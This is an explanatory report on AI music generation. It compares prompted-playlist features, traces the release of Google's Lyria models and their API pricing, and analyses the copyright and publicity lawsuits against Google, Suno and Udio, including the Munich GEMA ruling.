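Spotify's closest equivalent is Prompted Playlist, which it first offered to paying subscribers in New Zealand in December 2025. Spotify's *You're in Control* said the feature would draw on a user's entire listening history, "all the way back to day one". Spotify extended the feature to the United States and Canada in January, and said it also used current information about trends, charts and music culture.

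Apple and Spotify both use listening history, but Spotify encourages users to write rules about their own history. One of its sample prompts asks for songs the user loves but hasn't played this year. To answer that, a system has to check when the user played each song, not just rank songs by taste.

Spotify can also update a playlist as the user's listening changes. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* cites this as a large part of the tool's appeal, and describes a large language model that assembles playlists from years of listening data and a chatbot's general knowledge. Apple's instructions, by contrast, describe a playlist that stays the same until the user changes it.

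Spotify has expanded its feature faster than Apple has. In *3 Prompts to Try Using Prompted Playlist*, Spotify announced that the feature had arrived in the UK, Ireland, Australia and Sweden. When Spotify added podcasts, it listed seven countries in *Prompted Playlist Levels Up to Include Podcasts*. The feature was still in beta and worked in English, like Apple's.

YouTube Music's AI Playlist accepts typed and spoken requests, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube Music rolls out AI-powered playlist generator tool for Premium users*. It is available to paying subscribers on iPhones and Android phones. Chrome Unboxed gave "90s hardcore" and "upbeat lofi beats for working" as example requests. The selection methods are harder to compare because Google had shared few details at launch, as Android Authority's *YouTube Music now lets you create playlists just by describing a vibe*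 (2026) noted.

Apple Music's connection to ChatGPT is less personal than Playlist Playground. BGR's *4 New iOS 26.4 Features Coming To Apple Music* explained that ChatGPT couldn't see subscribers' listening history, so subscribers had to describe their tastes or share screenshots. Apple already has that history, which gives Playlist Playground an advantage even if ChatGPT's language model is better.

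### Whether this is generative AI

Playlist Playground usually generates a new title and description, probably with a language model. Whether it also generates the cover is less clear. Sargent called the available covers "auto generated", but the iPhone User Guide describes a choice of Apple templates, so the software may just put the playlist's title on a ready-made design.

The tracklist counts as generated if a language model writes out the songs one by one, which is technically the same process as writing a paragraph. If a ranking formula picks the 25 highest-scoring songs, the feature is a recommendation system that uses a language model to interpret the prompt. Most users couldn't tell from the results which method Apple uses.

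Apple uses the phrase "generate a playlist using artificial intelligence", which is accurate under either method. In 2024, Spotify's *AI Playlist Is Rolling Out in Beta* gave more detail, describing its AI Playlist tool as a combination of personalization technology and generative AI.

What Hi-Fi? argued that using AI to create playlists seems less problematic than giving AI-generated tracks a platform. This is true of the selection itself, but Playlist Playground might select AI-generated tracks if the Apple Music catalogue contains them. Apple hasn't said whether the feature takes account of the tags that disclose the use of AI.

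### Who gets paid

A song played from one of these playlists counts as a stream, just as if the listener had searched for it. Apple records which songs subscribers play and for how long, and uses this information to pay royalties. The money goes to the owners of the recording, often a record label, and the owners of the composition, who pay the performers and songwriters according to their contracts.

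Streaming services commonly divide a pool of revenue in proportion to plays. If the pool for recordings is $R$ and a song has $n$ of the $N$ total plays, its share is

$$\text{payment} = R \times \frac{n}{N}.$$

If a hypothetical $1 million pool were divided equally among 200 million plays, a song with 50,000 plays would earn $250. A song on the playlist that nobody plays would earn nothing.

Under this system, Playlist Playground mostly affects how the money is divided. If subscribers listen longer but pay the same monthly fee, $N$ rises and $R$ doesn't, so each play is worth less. Rights holders as a group gain only if the feature attracts subscribers or keeps them from leaving. Individual artists can gain or lose depending on which songs it selects, so a bias toward well-known tracks would reduce lesser-known musicians' income as well as their audience.

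No label or songwriter receives a streaming royalty when a user plays a generated track in Gemini, because the user isn't streaming anyone's recording. Any payment for the recordings used to train Lyria would be separate. Listening in Gemini doesn't directly shrink Apple Music's royalty pool, but the pool does shrink if people cancel their Apple Music subscriptions because they no longer need them.

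If a user publishes a Lyria 3 track on a streaming service, its plays could earn royalties from the same pool as other songs, and Playlist Playground could select it like any other song in the catalogue.

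## How Lyria moved from developer access to consumer apps

Lyria was more than two years old when Google added it to Gemini. Developers did not always get access first. Some YouTube creators had Lyria almost 17 months before Google offered it on Vertex AI, the cloud platform where businesses and developers use Google's models, and Gemini users had Lyria 3 five weeks before developers did.

| Date | Model | Product | Who could use it |
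|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Lyria | Dream Track | A small group of US YouTube creators |
| October 2024 | Lyria | Dream Track, instrumentals only | All US creators |
| 9 April 2025 | Lyria | Vertex AI | Customers approved by Google |
| 24 April 2025 | Lyria 2 | Music AI Sandbox | Invited musicians, and more in the US by sign-up |
| May 2025 | Lyria 2 | Vertex AI | Any Google Cloud customer |
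| 18 February 2026 | Lyria 3 | Gemini app | Signed-in adults worldwide |
| 25 March 2026 | Lyria 3 and 3 Pro | Gemini API and Vertex AI | Developers |
| 29 July 2026 | Lyria 3.5 | Google Flow Music | Users of that platform |
| 3–4 September 2026 | Lyria 3.5 | Gemini API and Gemini app | Developers and all Gemini users |

### YouTube creators and invited musicians

Google DeepMind and YouTube introduced the first Lyria together with Dream Track, an experiment for Shorts creators. Users typed a topic and chose one of nine singers and rappers who had agreed to take part, including Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain. As Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) explains, Lyria then generated the lyrics, the backing track and an imitation of the artist's voice at the same time. According to YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI*, the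 soundtracks could last up to 30 seconds, the same length as Gemini's first tracks in 2026.

Google gave professional musicians different tools. In August 2023, YouTube started the Music AI Incubator, a group of artists, songwriters and producers who gave the company feedback on AI, according to a post by its head of music, Lyor Cohen (YouTube, 2023). Google's researchers worked with the group on software that could turn a hummed tune into a guitar riff, beatboxing into a drum loop, or keyboard chords into a choir. Google shared Music AI Sandbox, its set of experimental tools, with musicians through the incubator.

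The next version of Dream Track made instrumentals, without famous voices. Neowin's *YouTube's Dream Track experiment lets you create 30-second sound tracks* describes how another small group of creators tested it by typing a prompt in English and choosing a genre. YouTube opened this version to every creator in the United States in October 2024, Social Media Today reported. These creators could also make longer clips in YouTube Create, a video-editing app.

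These users didn't need to write code or open a cloud account. YouTube calls people who post videos "creators", so many of these users were presumably amateurs. By late 2024, Lyria was already in a consumer product in one country, although that product made background music for videos rather than songs with words.

Google had another music tool for the public in 2024, MusicFX DJ. In that year's program for ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, Google DeepMind described a new version that made it easier "for anyone to generate music, interactively, in real time". MusicFX DJ offered Lyria RealTime by May 2025, according to the AI news site Data Phoenix, but it isn't clear whether the 2024 version also ran on a Lyria model. It is therefore weaker evidence than Dream Track that the public had Lyria before developers.

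### Developers get access in 2025

Lyria came to Vertex AI on 9 April 2025 with restricted access. Barkley (2025), in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models*, called the release a "preview with allowlist" and told interested companies to contact their Google Cloud account representative. *Music Generation for Pros*, from DeepLearning.AI, likewise described the users as developers Google had approved in advance. For people in the United States, Dream Track was therefore easier to access than Lyria on Vertex AI.

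Barkley was selling Lyria mainly as a replacement for stock music. Companies could generate soundtracks for advertisements, podcasts or shops in minutes instead of searching for royalty-free tracks and paying to license them.

Two weeks later Google introduced Lyria 2 in Music AI Sandbox and invited more US musicians, songwriters and producers to sign up. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) shows that these musicians could place their own lyrics on a timeline, set the tempo and key, upload a clip for Lyria to continue, or change the style of one part. Ten months later Google gave many more people access to Lyria by adding Lyria 3 to Gemini, but without comparable editing tools.

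Adrie, a musician who tried the Sandbox, had mixed feelings about AI and thought music would always need a human touch. Adrie found the tools useful for experimenting with rhythms and sounds, but added, "It's not as simple as typing a prompt and getting a perfect song". Gemini's music feature later let users generate a song by typing a prompt.

In May 2025 Google opened Lyria 2 more widely, through Vertex AI and YouTube Shorts, as The Decoder reported. The Vertex AI version is "generally available", meaning customers no longer need special approval. It makes only instrumentals, each 32.8 seconds long, and accepts prompts only in US English. Developers can list things they don't want in the music and set a seed, a number that makes the model give consistent results for the same prompt.

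Lyria RealTime, which Google introduced with Lyria 2, works more like an instrument. It generates a continuous stream of music while the user changes the mix of genres and sounds. Google released an API for it in 2025 and let people try it in AI Studio. At I/O, Google's annual developer conference, the musician Toro y Moi used it on stage with a 16-knob controller, according to Google's *How we used generative media at I/O 2025*.

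YouTube continued to build its own tools on Lyria. In September 2025 it released Speech to Song, which uses Lyria 2 to turn dialogue from existing videos into soundtracks. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube creators hit by music copyright claims can now replace tracks* describes both this tool and a newer YouTube feature that generates an instrumental to replace music in a video after a copyright claim. YouTube hasn't named the model behind the newer feature, so it may not be Lyria.

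### Consumers get Lyria 3 first

Google released Lyria 3 in both Gemini and Dream Track on 18 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Lyria 3 music generation model* (2026). The Gemini version was open to adults worldwide in eight languages, while Dream Track was still much more restricted. In March, YouTube's help page *Create AI-generated soundtrack in Shorts with Dream Track* listed the tool as available only to creators in the United States and artists who had opted in, and told users of the YouTube Create app to write their prompts in English.

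YouTube has since opened Dream Track to creators in the UK and everywhere else outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Creators must set YouTube to English on their device, but they can write prompts in other supported languages.

Dream Track is also less flexible than Gemini. In the main YouTube app, a prompt can have at most 50 characters, which is enough for a short description of the music but not for a verse of lyrics. Gemini gives users a music file they can use elsewhere, while Dream Track users can't download the soundtrack by itself, only some of the Shorts that contain it.

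Developers had to wait until 25 March for Lyria 3, when Google added Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3 Pro to the Gemini API and Lyria 3 Pro to Vertex AI. Gupta and Miyara (2026) promoted the Vertex AI release in *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* on 7 April, but Google Cloud gives 25 March as the release date.

Google also announced on 25 March that Lyria 3 was coming to Google Vids, its video-making app, for Workspace customers and subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans. Google expected the rollout to start that week, but PPC Land, a digital advertising news site, dates the feature to 2 April.

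Consumers got access to 30-second tracks five weeks before developers did, but developers and paying Gemini users got access to three-minute songs on the same day. Google therefore does not always release its music models to consumers first.

#### Longer tracks for more Gemini users

At first, Gemini offered three-minute tracks only on the more expensive plans. Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) lists AI Pro and AI Ultra for consumers. The workplace plans it lists include Business Standard and Enterprise Standard but not the cheaper Starter versions.

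On 9 April Google extended access to users of the Starter plans, editions for schools and nonprofits, and AI Plus, a cheaper consumer subscription. The minimum age remained 18, even on school accounts, so the change helped teachers and university students more than most schoolchildren. Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026) lists the same eight languages as in February.

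Press reports and Google's notices differ on who got the longer tracks and when. 9to5Google included AI Plus subscribers on 25 March, two weeks before Google did. Jetstream, a technology blog, reported that Google extended the longer tracks to free users on 9 April, with a daily limit, but Google's notice for that day doesn't list free accounts. Google is the better authority on its own plans, though it may have given some people access before updating its notices.

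#### ProducerAI and Google Flow Music

Days after the February launch, Google acquired ProducerAI, a music-making service formerly called Riffusion, according to *Gemini's Music Generator*. ProducerAI is for people who want to work on a song over several rounds. Google describes it as "agentic", meaning that it can carry out several steps toward a goal instead of answering one prompt. In March, Google put Lyria 3 Pro into ProducerAI and made it available worldwide to free and paying users.

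Free users of ProducerAI could therefore make three-minute songs with Lyria while the Gemini app still reserved them for paying subscribers.

Google again started with a specialist product when it released Lyria 3.5. The model came to Google Flow Music on 29 July (Google, 2026) and to the other products about five weeks later.

### Lyria 3.5 and the current position

Lyria 3.5 reached the Gemini API on 3 September and the Gemini app a day later. Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) announced it for all users globally, on the web and on phones, with a choice of short or longer tracks. Users no longer need a subscription to make longer tracks. The announcement also covers AI Studio and Google Vids.

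Google listed the API version as a public preview, according to PPC Land and Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google's API release notes now describe the same release as generally available, so Google probably changed the label afterwards. The difference matters to businesses because Google warns that preview models can change and have stricter limits on how often software can call them.

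The release notes contain no newer Lyria model up to 13 October 2026.

### What changes when someone uses the API

A person can make a birthday song for a friend by opening Gemini, choosing "Create music" and typing a request. A company that wants a different birthday song in each of 10,000 customers' videos needs an API so its software can send the requests and collect the songs.

#### Account and code

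To call the Gemini API, a developer needs an API key, a code that links each request to an account. The developer's program sends the name of the model and the prompt, and gets back audio and lyrics. The program then has to save the song and play it or put it into a video. The Gemini app does all of this for its users.

Using Lyria 2 through Vertex AI takes more preparation. A developer has to sign in to Google Cloud, create a project, turn on the Vertex AI API and set up authentication. The API returns the audio as encoded text, which the developer's program must convert into a WAV file. Customers who don't want to write code can use a web page called Media Studio, but they still need a Google Cloud project.

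#### Price and billing

Gemini users can make songs for free or as part of a monthly subscription, up to a daily limit. API users pay for each song. Google charges these prices in US dollars:

| Model | Price per request | Free tier in the API |
|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Clip, 30 seconds | $0.04 | None |
| Lyria 3 Pro, full song | $0.08 | None |
| Lyria 3.5, full song | $0.08 | None |

The price for Lyria 3.5 comes from Tech Dev Notes. Short clips still use Lyria 3 Clip.

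A full song costs the same whether it lasts one minute or three. Six 30-second clips cost $0.24, three times as much as one three-minute song. The company with 10,000 customers would pay $800 to generate one full song for each, assuming it used every result.

In practice it would probably pay more, because each new attempt is another request. A developer who generates ten full songs and keeps one spends $0.80. Testing ten prompts with the clip model and then making one full song costs $0.48. For a small project, the developer's time is likely to cost far more than the music.

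Google says AI Studio is generally free to use. It marks some models that have no free API tier as available for testing there, but Lyria 3 doesn't have that mark, so developers may have to pay to generate songs in AI Studio. Prices can also differ on Vertex AI, which Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

A developer can run up a large bill if a programming mistake makes software request thousands of songs, whereas a free Gemini user who makes too many has to wait. In March 2026 Google introduced spending caps for API projects. According to PPC Land, this came seven months after a billing bug charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they hadn't used.

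#### Terms

Google doesn't use content from paid API calls to improve its products. In 2025, Barkley also promised Vertex AI customers that Google wouldn't train its models on their data. These promises matter to a company whose prompts might describe an unreleased film or advertisement.

Google offered Lyria 3 Pro on Vertex AI under preview terms that allow commercial use. Customers can put the model into a finished product and share the music with other people. Like Gemini users, they must follow Google's rules on prohibited uses. Google checks the output of both the Gemini app and the API against existing content.

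Companies can also resell access to Lyria inside their own products. Gupta and Miyara quote two early customers, Artlist and Freepik, which supply music, images and other material to video makers and designers. In July 2026 the marketing software company Typeface added a Lyria tool that checks a video's length and tone and generates a matching soundtrack, PPC Land reported. A count of Gemini's music users would not include people who use Lyria only through that tool.

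## Training rights, imitation and ownership of the output

Google defends Lyria by claiming that it has a right to use the music it trained the model on, that this right covers training a music generator, and that Gemini's filters and its handling of artists' names keep the songs from copying anyone. Independent musicians are challenging these claims in a federal court in Chicago, which apparently hadn't ruled on them by early December 2026. The older cases against Suno and Udio give some idea of how courts might treat Google's arguments.

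### What Google says about the training data

At the February launch, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" when it trained Lyria 3. The model card describes how Google filtered the recordings but not whose they were. In March, according to The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro*, Google said it had trained the model on material that YouTube and Google have "a right to use" under their terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law. It declined to give more detail.

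These are very different kinds of right. People accept the terms of service when they upload a video. Partner agreements are contracts that YouTube negotiates with record labels and other rights holders. "Applicable law" requires no agreement from anyone. In the United States it presumably means fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Google hasn't said how much of the music falls under each. If it relies on applicable law for most of the music, its statement could be accurate even though most of the musicians never agreed.

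Complete Music Update's *Google had every opportunity to train its AI legally* argued that Google has not named any agreement or license that covers training, and that permission from the big labels would not extend to independent artists. Universal signed a new licensing deal with YouTube in October 2025, and its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said the deal included "guardrails" on generative AI. Those guardrails could limit training, require payment for it, or do neither. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* cited a January 2024 Billboard report that Google had trained earlier music models on copyrighted recordings before it approached the owners about licenses.

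The musicians who sued Google draw some of their evidence from the company's own research. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*, they cite a 2022 paper that describes collecting about 50 million internet music videos, taking a 30-second clip from each and keeping 44 million clips, or nearly 370,000 hours. They also cite a 2023 paper that describes training on 5 million clips totaling 280,000 hours. The musicians note that neither paper mentions a license.

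In their complaint, the plaintiffs combine the figures from the two papers into "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music" and allege that Google used it all to train Lyria 3. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) described this as the artists' own music, which can't be right, since 280,000 hours is about 32 years of continuous sound and there are 11 plaintiffs. The papers are about earlier systems, so they are good evidence of how Google's researchers gathered music in 2022 and 2023 but weaker evidence of what went into Lyria 3.

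Google (2026) called the claim that it had trained on these particular works an "unsupported hypothesis" in the brief supporting its motion to dismiss. It said the musicians' only basis was that their songs were on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria. That is a fair description of the evidence, but Google is withholding the information that would settle the matter. The labels suing Suno were in the same position in 2024. They named 560 recordings in their first complaint because, they say, Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on. After the court process gave them access to the training data, they listed 60,202 more.

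### Whether uploading a song licenses training

The musicians filed their suit, *Kogon v. Google*, on 6 March 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. They include the New York singer Sam Kogon and David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, and they want to represent a class of other independent artists. Besides damages, they want Google to destroy the training datasets and, if necessary, delete or modify the model's parameters, according to Kimbarovsky, Schapiro and colleagues' *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), a filing by lawyers for both sides.

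On 8 June Google asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. Its main argument is that people who upload music to YouTube give Google and its affiliates a free, worldwide license to use it, including to reproduce it and "prepare derivative works". The affiliates include the rest of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), the musicians replied that the terms allow use "in connection with the service", which they say doesn't include copying whole music catalogues to train and sell a competing generator. In its brief, Google emphasizes that the terms also allow use in connection with YouTube's business and that of its affiliates. YouTube's license clause contains both phrases, so the dispute depends largely on whether building Lyria counts as part of an affiliate's business. Google has the stronger argument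 on the wording alone, but the musicians' reading is closer to what someone posting a video would expect, which is that YouTube will store, recommend and play it.

Google's argument is weaker on who agreed to the license. The musicians don't concede that they uploaded their work themselves, or that whoever did had authority to license it for every owner. A distributor often delivers an independent release to YouTube, and a song may have several writers. Someone who uploads a recording can't license a co-writer's share of the composition without authority. The license defense is therefore strongest against a musician who wrote, recorded and uploaded a song alone, and it helps Google little where a fan posted the video.

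Google's brief cites two cases in which courts relied on the same terms to dismiss claims, but neither involved training a music generator. In July, Google filed a reply, covered in MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026), arguing that the musicians were trying to narrow a plainly worded license.

Google raises many other objections, including that some plaintiffs hadn't registered their copyrights when they sued. The musicians accuse Google of bypassing technical protections, but Google says it didn't need to bypass any to reach files on its own service. It also cites *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision, to argue that it isn't liable for what users generate unless it induced them to infringe. These objections could remove much of the case. But for plaintiffs with registered works, the license is the only defense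 Google offers in the motion against the central claim, that it copied their music to train Lyria. If the judge finds the license too uncertain to decide at this stage, that claim will go ahead.

Google would then argue fair use, which Kimbarovsky, Schapiro and colleagues list among its planned defenses. Complete Music Update pointed out that Google might benefit commercially even if courts reject fair use for AI training. Every developer would then need licenses, and Google already has contracts with the industry and a system for tracking who owns what.

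### Copying a recording, a song, a voice or a style

Google's third claim is about Gemini's output. US law treats recordings, compositions, voices and styles differently, so whether a generated song copies someone unlawfully depends on what it takes from them.

Copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds themselves, so it doesn't stop anyone from making new sounds that imitate them, however closely. A generated track that only sounds like a famous recording therefore doesn't usually infringe the copyright in that recording, although copying the recording to train the model might.

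Copyright in a composition, unlike copyright in a sound recording, can be infringed by a new performance of the same melody or lyrics that uses none of the original audio. A generator that produces a well-known chorus in a new voice may therefore still be copying. The two copyrights often have different owners, who can sue separately.

Copyright doesn't protect a voice as such, but state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, often do. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a former backing singer had imitated Bette Midler in a car advertisement, and a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. In 2024 Tennessee extended its right-of-publicity law to cover simulated voices.

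Copyright generally doesn't protect musical style, so anyone can use the blues, a slow tempo or a quiet verse followed by a loud chorus. But the boundary between a style and a composition can be hard to find. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and a dissenting judge objected that the decision let Gaye's family copyright a musical style.

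#### A prompt that names a singer

Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Gemini uses an artist's name as "broad creative inspiration" and makes a track with a similar style or mood. If a user asks for a breakup ballad like Adele's and gets a slow piano song about heartbreak that has a new tune and shares only style or mood with her work, the song probably copies nothing that copyright protects.

A generated song with the tune of "Someone Like You" may infringe the composition. Google says its filters check outputs against existing content, and these should ideally catch such a song, but it hasn't explained how they work or how often they fail. Matching audio against a database works well for finding duplicate recordings, but a familiar melody in a new key, with a new singer and new instruments, is harder to recognize.

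Voice is the most difficult part because a model that has learned to associate Adele's name with a certain kind of singing could imitate her voice while following an instruction about style. Lyria 3.5's safety filters now block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics, according to *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026). So Gemini should refuse to sing in Adele's voice but may still accept her name as a guide to style. The distinction is a fine one for a singer whose style consists largely of how they sing. Google avoided the problem in the first Dream Track by getting permission from the nine artists whose voices it imitated.

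Yawili and Hamed Torres acknowledged that the approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that violate their rights. The musicians in Illinois cite this as evidence that Google knew its system would infringe. Google replies that general awareness of a risk doesn't show an intention to help anyone infringe, and that the musicians haven't identified any infringing track. Google is right that an imperfect filter proves little by itself, but the admission weakens any argument that the filters are enough to prevent infringement, especially as Google hasn't published an error rate.

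The musicians also accuse Google of false endorsement, meaning that listeners could mistake Lyria's singing for theirs, and of taking "voiceprints", measurements that identify a person by voice, in breach of an Illinois privacy law. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*, Google answers that the plaintiffs' voices aren't distinctive or famous enough for confusion, and that a public model with the same architecture as Lyria contains no trace of voiceprints. In a footnote to its brief, Google concedes that the YouTube license doesn't itself satisfy the privacy law, which requires a separate written release, but it argues that federal copyright law overrides the claim.

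A case against Suno may test artist-name prompts sooner. In August 2026 the songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery and two other plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in federal court in Boston under publicity and privacy laws rather than copyright law. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that another 16 musicians and estates, including The Chicks, joined in November. The plaintiffs allege that typing "Franz Nicolay" into Suno's latest model, v6, produces accordion-led folk-punk like Nicolay's, and that "Willie Colón" produces trombone salsa with Colón's name in the lyrics.

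Suno answers that its models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. Google describes Gemini in much the same way, so a ruling that this isn't enough would be bad for both companies, but there has been no such ruling. On 25 November the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint. Houghton nevertheless treated the denial as a sign of growing legal danger for Suno.

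The plaintiffs also argue that a record label can license a recording but not the performer's identity. If they are right, Google's agreements with labels wouldn't protect it from a singer's claim over an imitated voice.

### The record companies against Suno and Udio

Universal, Warner and Sony sued both startups in June 2024, Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Since then the three companies have taken different paths:

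| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled in October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 | Settled in November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing as of April 2026 |

The settlements have turned opponents into business partners. Universal agreed to build a licensed AI music platform with Udio. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported in September that Warner's agreement with Suno had led Suno to train on licensed music. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only music licensed from partners including Warner, BMG and Believe. Universal and Sony dispute this. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) summarizes their argument as a claim that Suno found "a roundabout way" to train v6 on unlicensed music.

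In August 2026 Universal and Sony tried to add 61,026 works to their original case against Suno. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused but suggested a separate suit, which they filed on 18 September. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, so Suno could owe up to $84 million for the 560 recordings in the original case and about $9 billion for the 60,202 in the second. Courts can award far less, but the second figure gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

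PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno again admitted using YT-DLP, a program that downloads videos, to collect training audio from YouTube. Suno argues that this was fair use. At the end of October it asked Saylor to pause the second case until the court has decided the fair use question in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial. So a ruling on whether Suno's training was lawful in the United States is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

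That decision will partly concern the market for human recordings. The labels argue that large volumes of generated music dilute this market even when no single track copies a human recording. If the court agrees, the ruling could matter a great deal to Google, because its filters can only detect copies.

#### How the startups got the music

The remaining labels also accuse Suno and Udio of stream-ripping, or capturing a permanent copy of something that a website only streams. YouTube hides the address of each audio file behind a frequently changed code known as the rolling cipher. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, but not one that only prevents copying. Udio argued that YouTube's system only prevents copying, since anyone can watch the videos.

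On 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York let Sony's claim against Udio continue. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that he considered the allegations sufficient, though Sony must still prove them. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that Sony has since filed a second suit in New York over thousands more recordings, apparently also against Udio, after the court refused to let it expand the first.

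Google differs most from the startups in its access to music. It owns YouTube and holds the files, so it could train on them without ripping a stream. The musicians in Illinois allege that Google also obtained music through outside vendors that bypassed protections, but they make this claim on "information and belief" and don't name a vendor or a tool.

#### Who receives the licensing money

Licenses don't end the dispute over pay. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner. The union says the labels licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Google's partner agreements could raise the same question, but Google hasn't disclosed whether they include payment for training.

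The major labels don't seem to have sued Google over Lyria. They earn money from YouTube and negotiate with it regularly, so they have other ways to press their demands. Independent musicians have less leverage, which may explain why they went to court first.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any American one on AI music. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in favor of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA had sued Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

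GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's title, original lyrics and general style into Suno, but gave it no melody or harmony. For "Forever Young", the style was 1980s synth-pop with male voices. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, and only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two tracks per prompt, so the 338 prompts used in all gave GEMA about 676 tracks to choose from. It gave the court the ones that showed the copying most clearly, and said others infringed too.

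Suno replied that its model contains only statistical relationships, and that GEMA had forced the resemblance by supplying the lyrics. The court sided with GEMA. According to *GEMA v Suno*, an analysis on the legal blog TechnoLlama, the court reasoned that if a model can produce something substantially similar to a song from its training data, the song is still present in the model's parameters, and storing it there is itself a form of copying. Copyright lawyers call this memorization.

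European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court held that Suno couldn't rely on it, because Suno had ripped the songs from YouTube and so lacked lawful access to them, and because GEMA had formally reserved its rights. The exception also didn't cover keeping the songs in the model.

#### Training outside Europe

The Munich court applied US law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and concluded that it wasn't fair use, as SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports. An American judge had earlier found AI training on books highly transformative, meaning that the training used the books for a new purpose. The Munich court considered Suno's case different because Suno's model had produced recognizable copies, which could compete with the originals.

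It then ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in a model in Germany, and distributing the altered versions. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order to pay damages covers only four of the six songs and excludes the training in the United States.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can bring claims over foreign training to this court, and only if those claims are linked to a German case. TechnoLlama doubted that a US court would enforce the order. The ruling wasn't final in August, according to the law firm CMS, and GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI is under appeal.

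TechnoLlama also objected that hardly anyone would use Suno to hear "Rasputin" when the original is on YouTube and Spotify. Tests designed to extract a copy show that a model can produce one, but not how often ordinary users get one. The objection seems right about how much harm the outputs do. It is less persuasive against the finding on memorization, since a model given only lyrics and a genre shouldn't produce the original tune unless it has learned it.

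#### What it could mean for Google

The ruling doesn't bind Google, and nobody has published a similar test of Lyria. Google also has a better argument that it obtained the music lawfully. Lyria 3.5's block on copyrighted lyrics should stop users from entering GEMA's prompts, which would prevent some copying and make memorization harder to demonstrate.

But if the Munich court is right, filtering Lyria's output wouldn't be enough to protect Google. GEMA argued that Suno's later safeguards dealt with outputs and left the songs in the model. Similarly, if Lyria had memorized a song, Google would still be storing it even if a filter caught every copied chorus. Google's strongest defense would be evidence that Lyria hasn't memorized songs, from tests like those Evans and colleagues carried out for Stable Audio Open.

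### What a Gemini user owns

Someone who makes a song in Gemini can play it at a party or post it online, as long as they follow Google's rules on prohibited uses. Google's general terms of service state that the company won't claim ownership of original content that its services generate. The terms for API users add that Google may generate the same or similar content for other people.

This permission applies only between the user and Google. If a generated chorus copies an existing song, the songwriter hasn't agreed to that use and can object when the user publishes it.

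It also doesn't give the user a copyright. In January 2025 a US Copyright Office report on whether AI output can be copyrighted concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. The Office noted that identical prompts can produce different results, as they do with Lyria, and rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times and choosing the best result amounts to authorship. Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright law requires a human author.

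If a user types one sentence and downloads the result, US copyright probably doesn't protect the music, the recording or the lyrics that Gemini wrote. A café could use the song as its jingle, but it probably couldn't use copyright to stop a rival from playing it.

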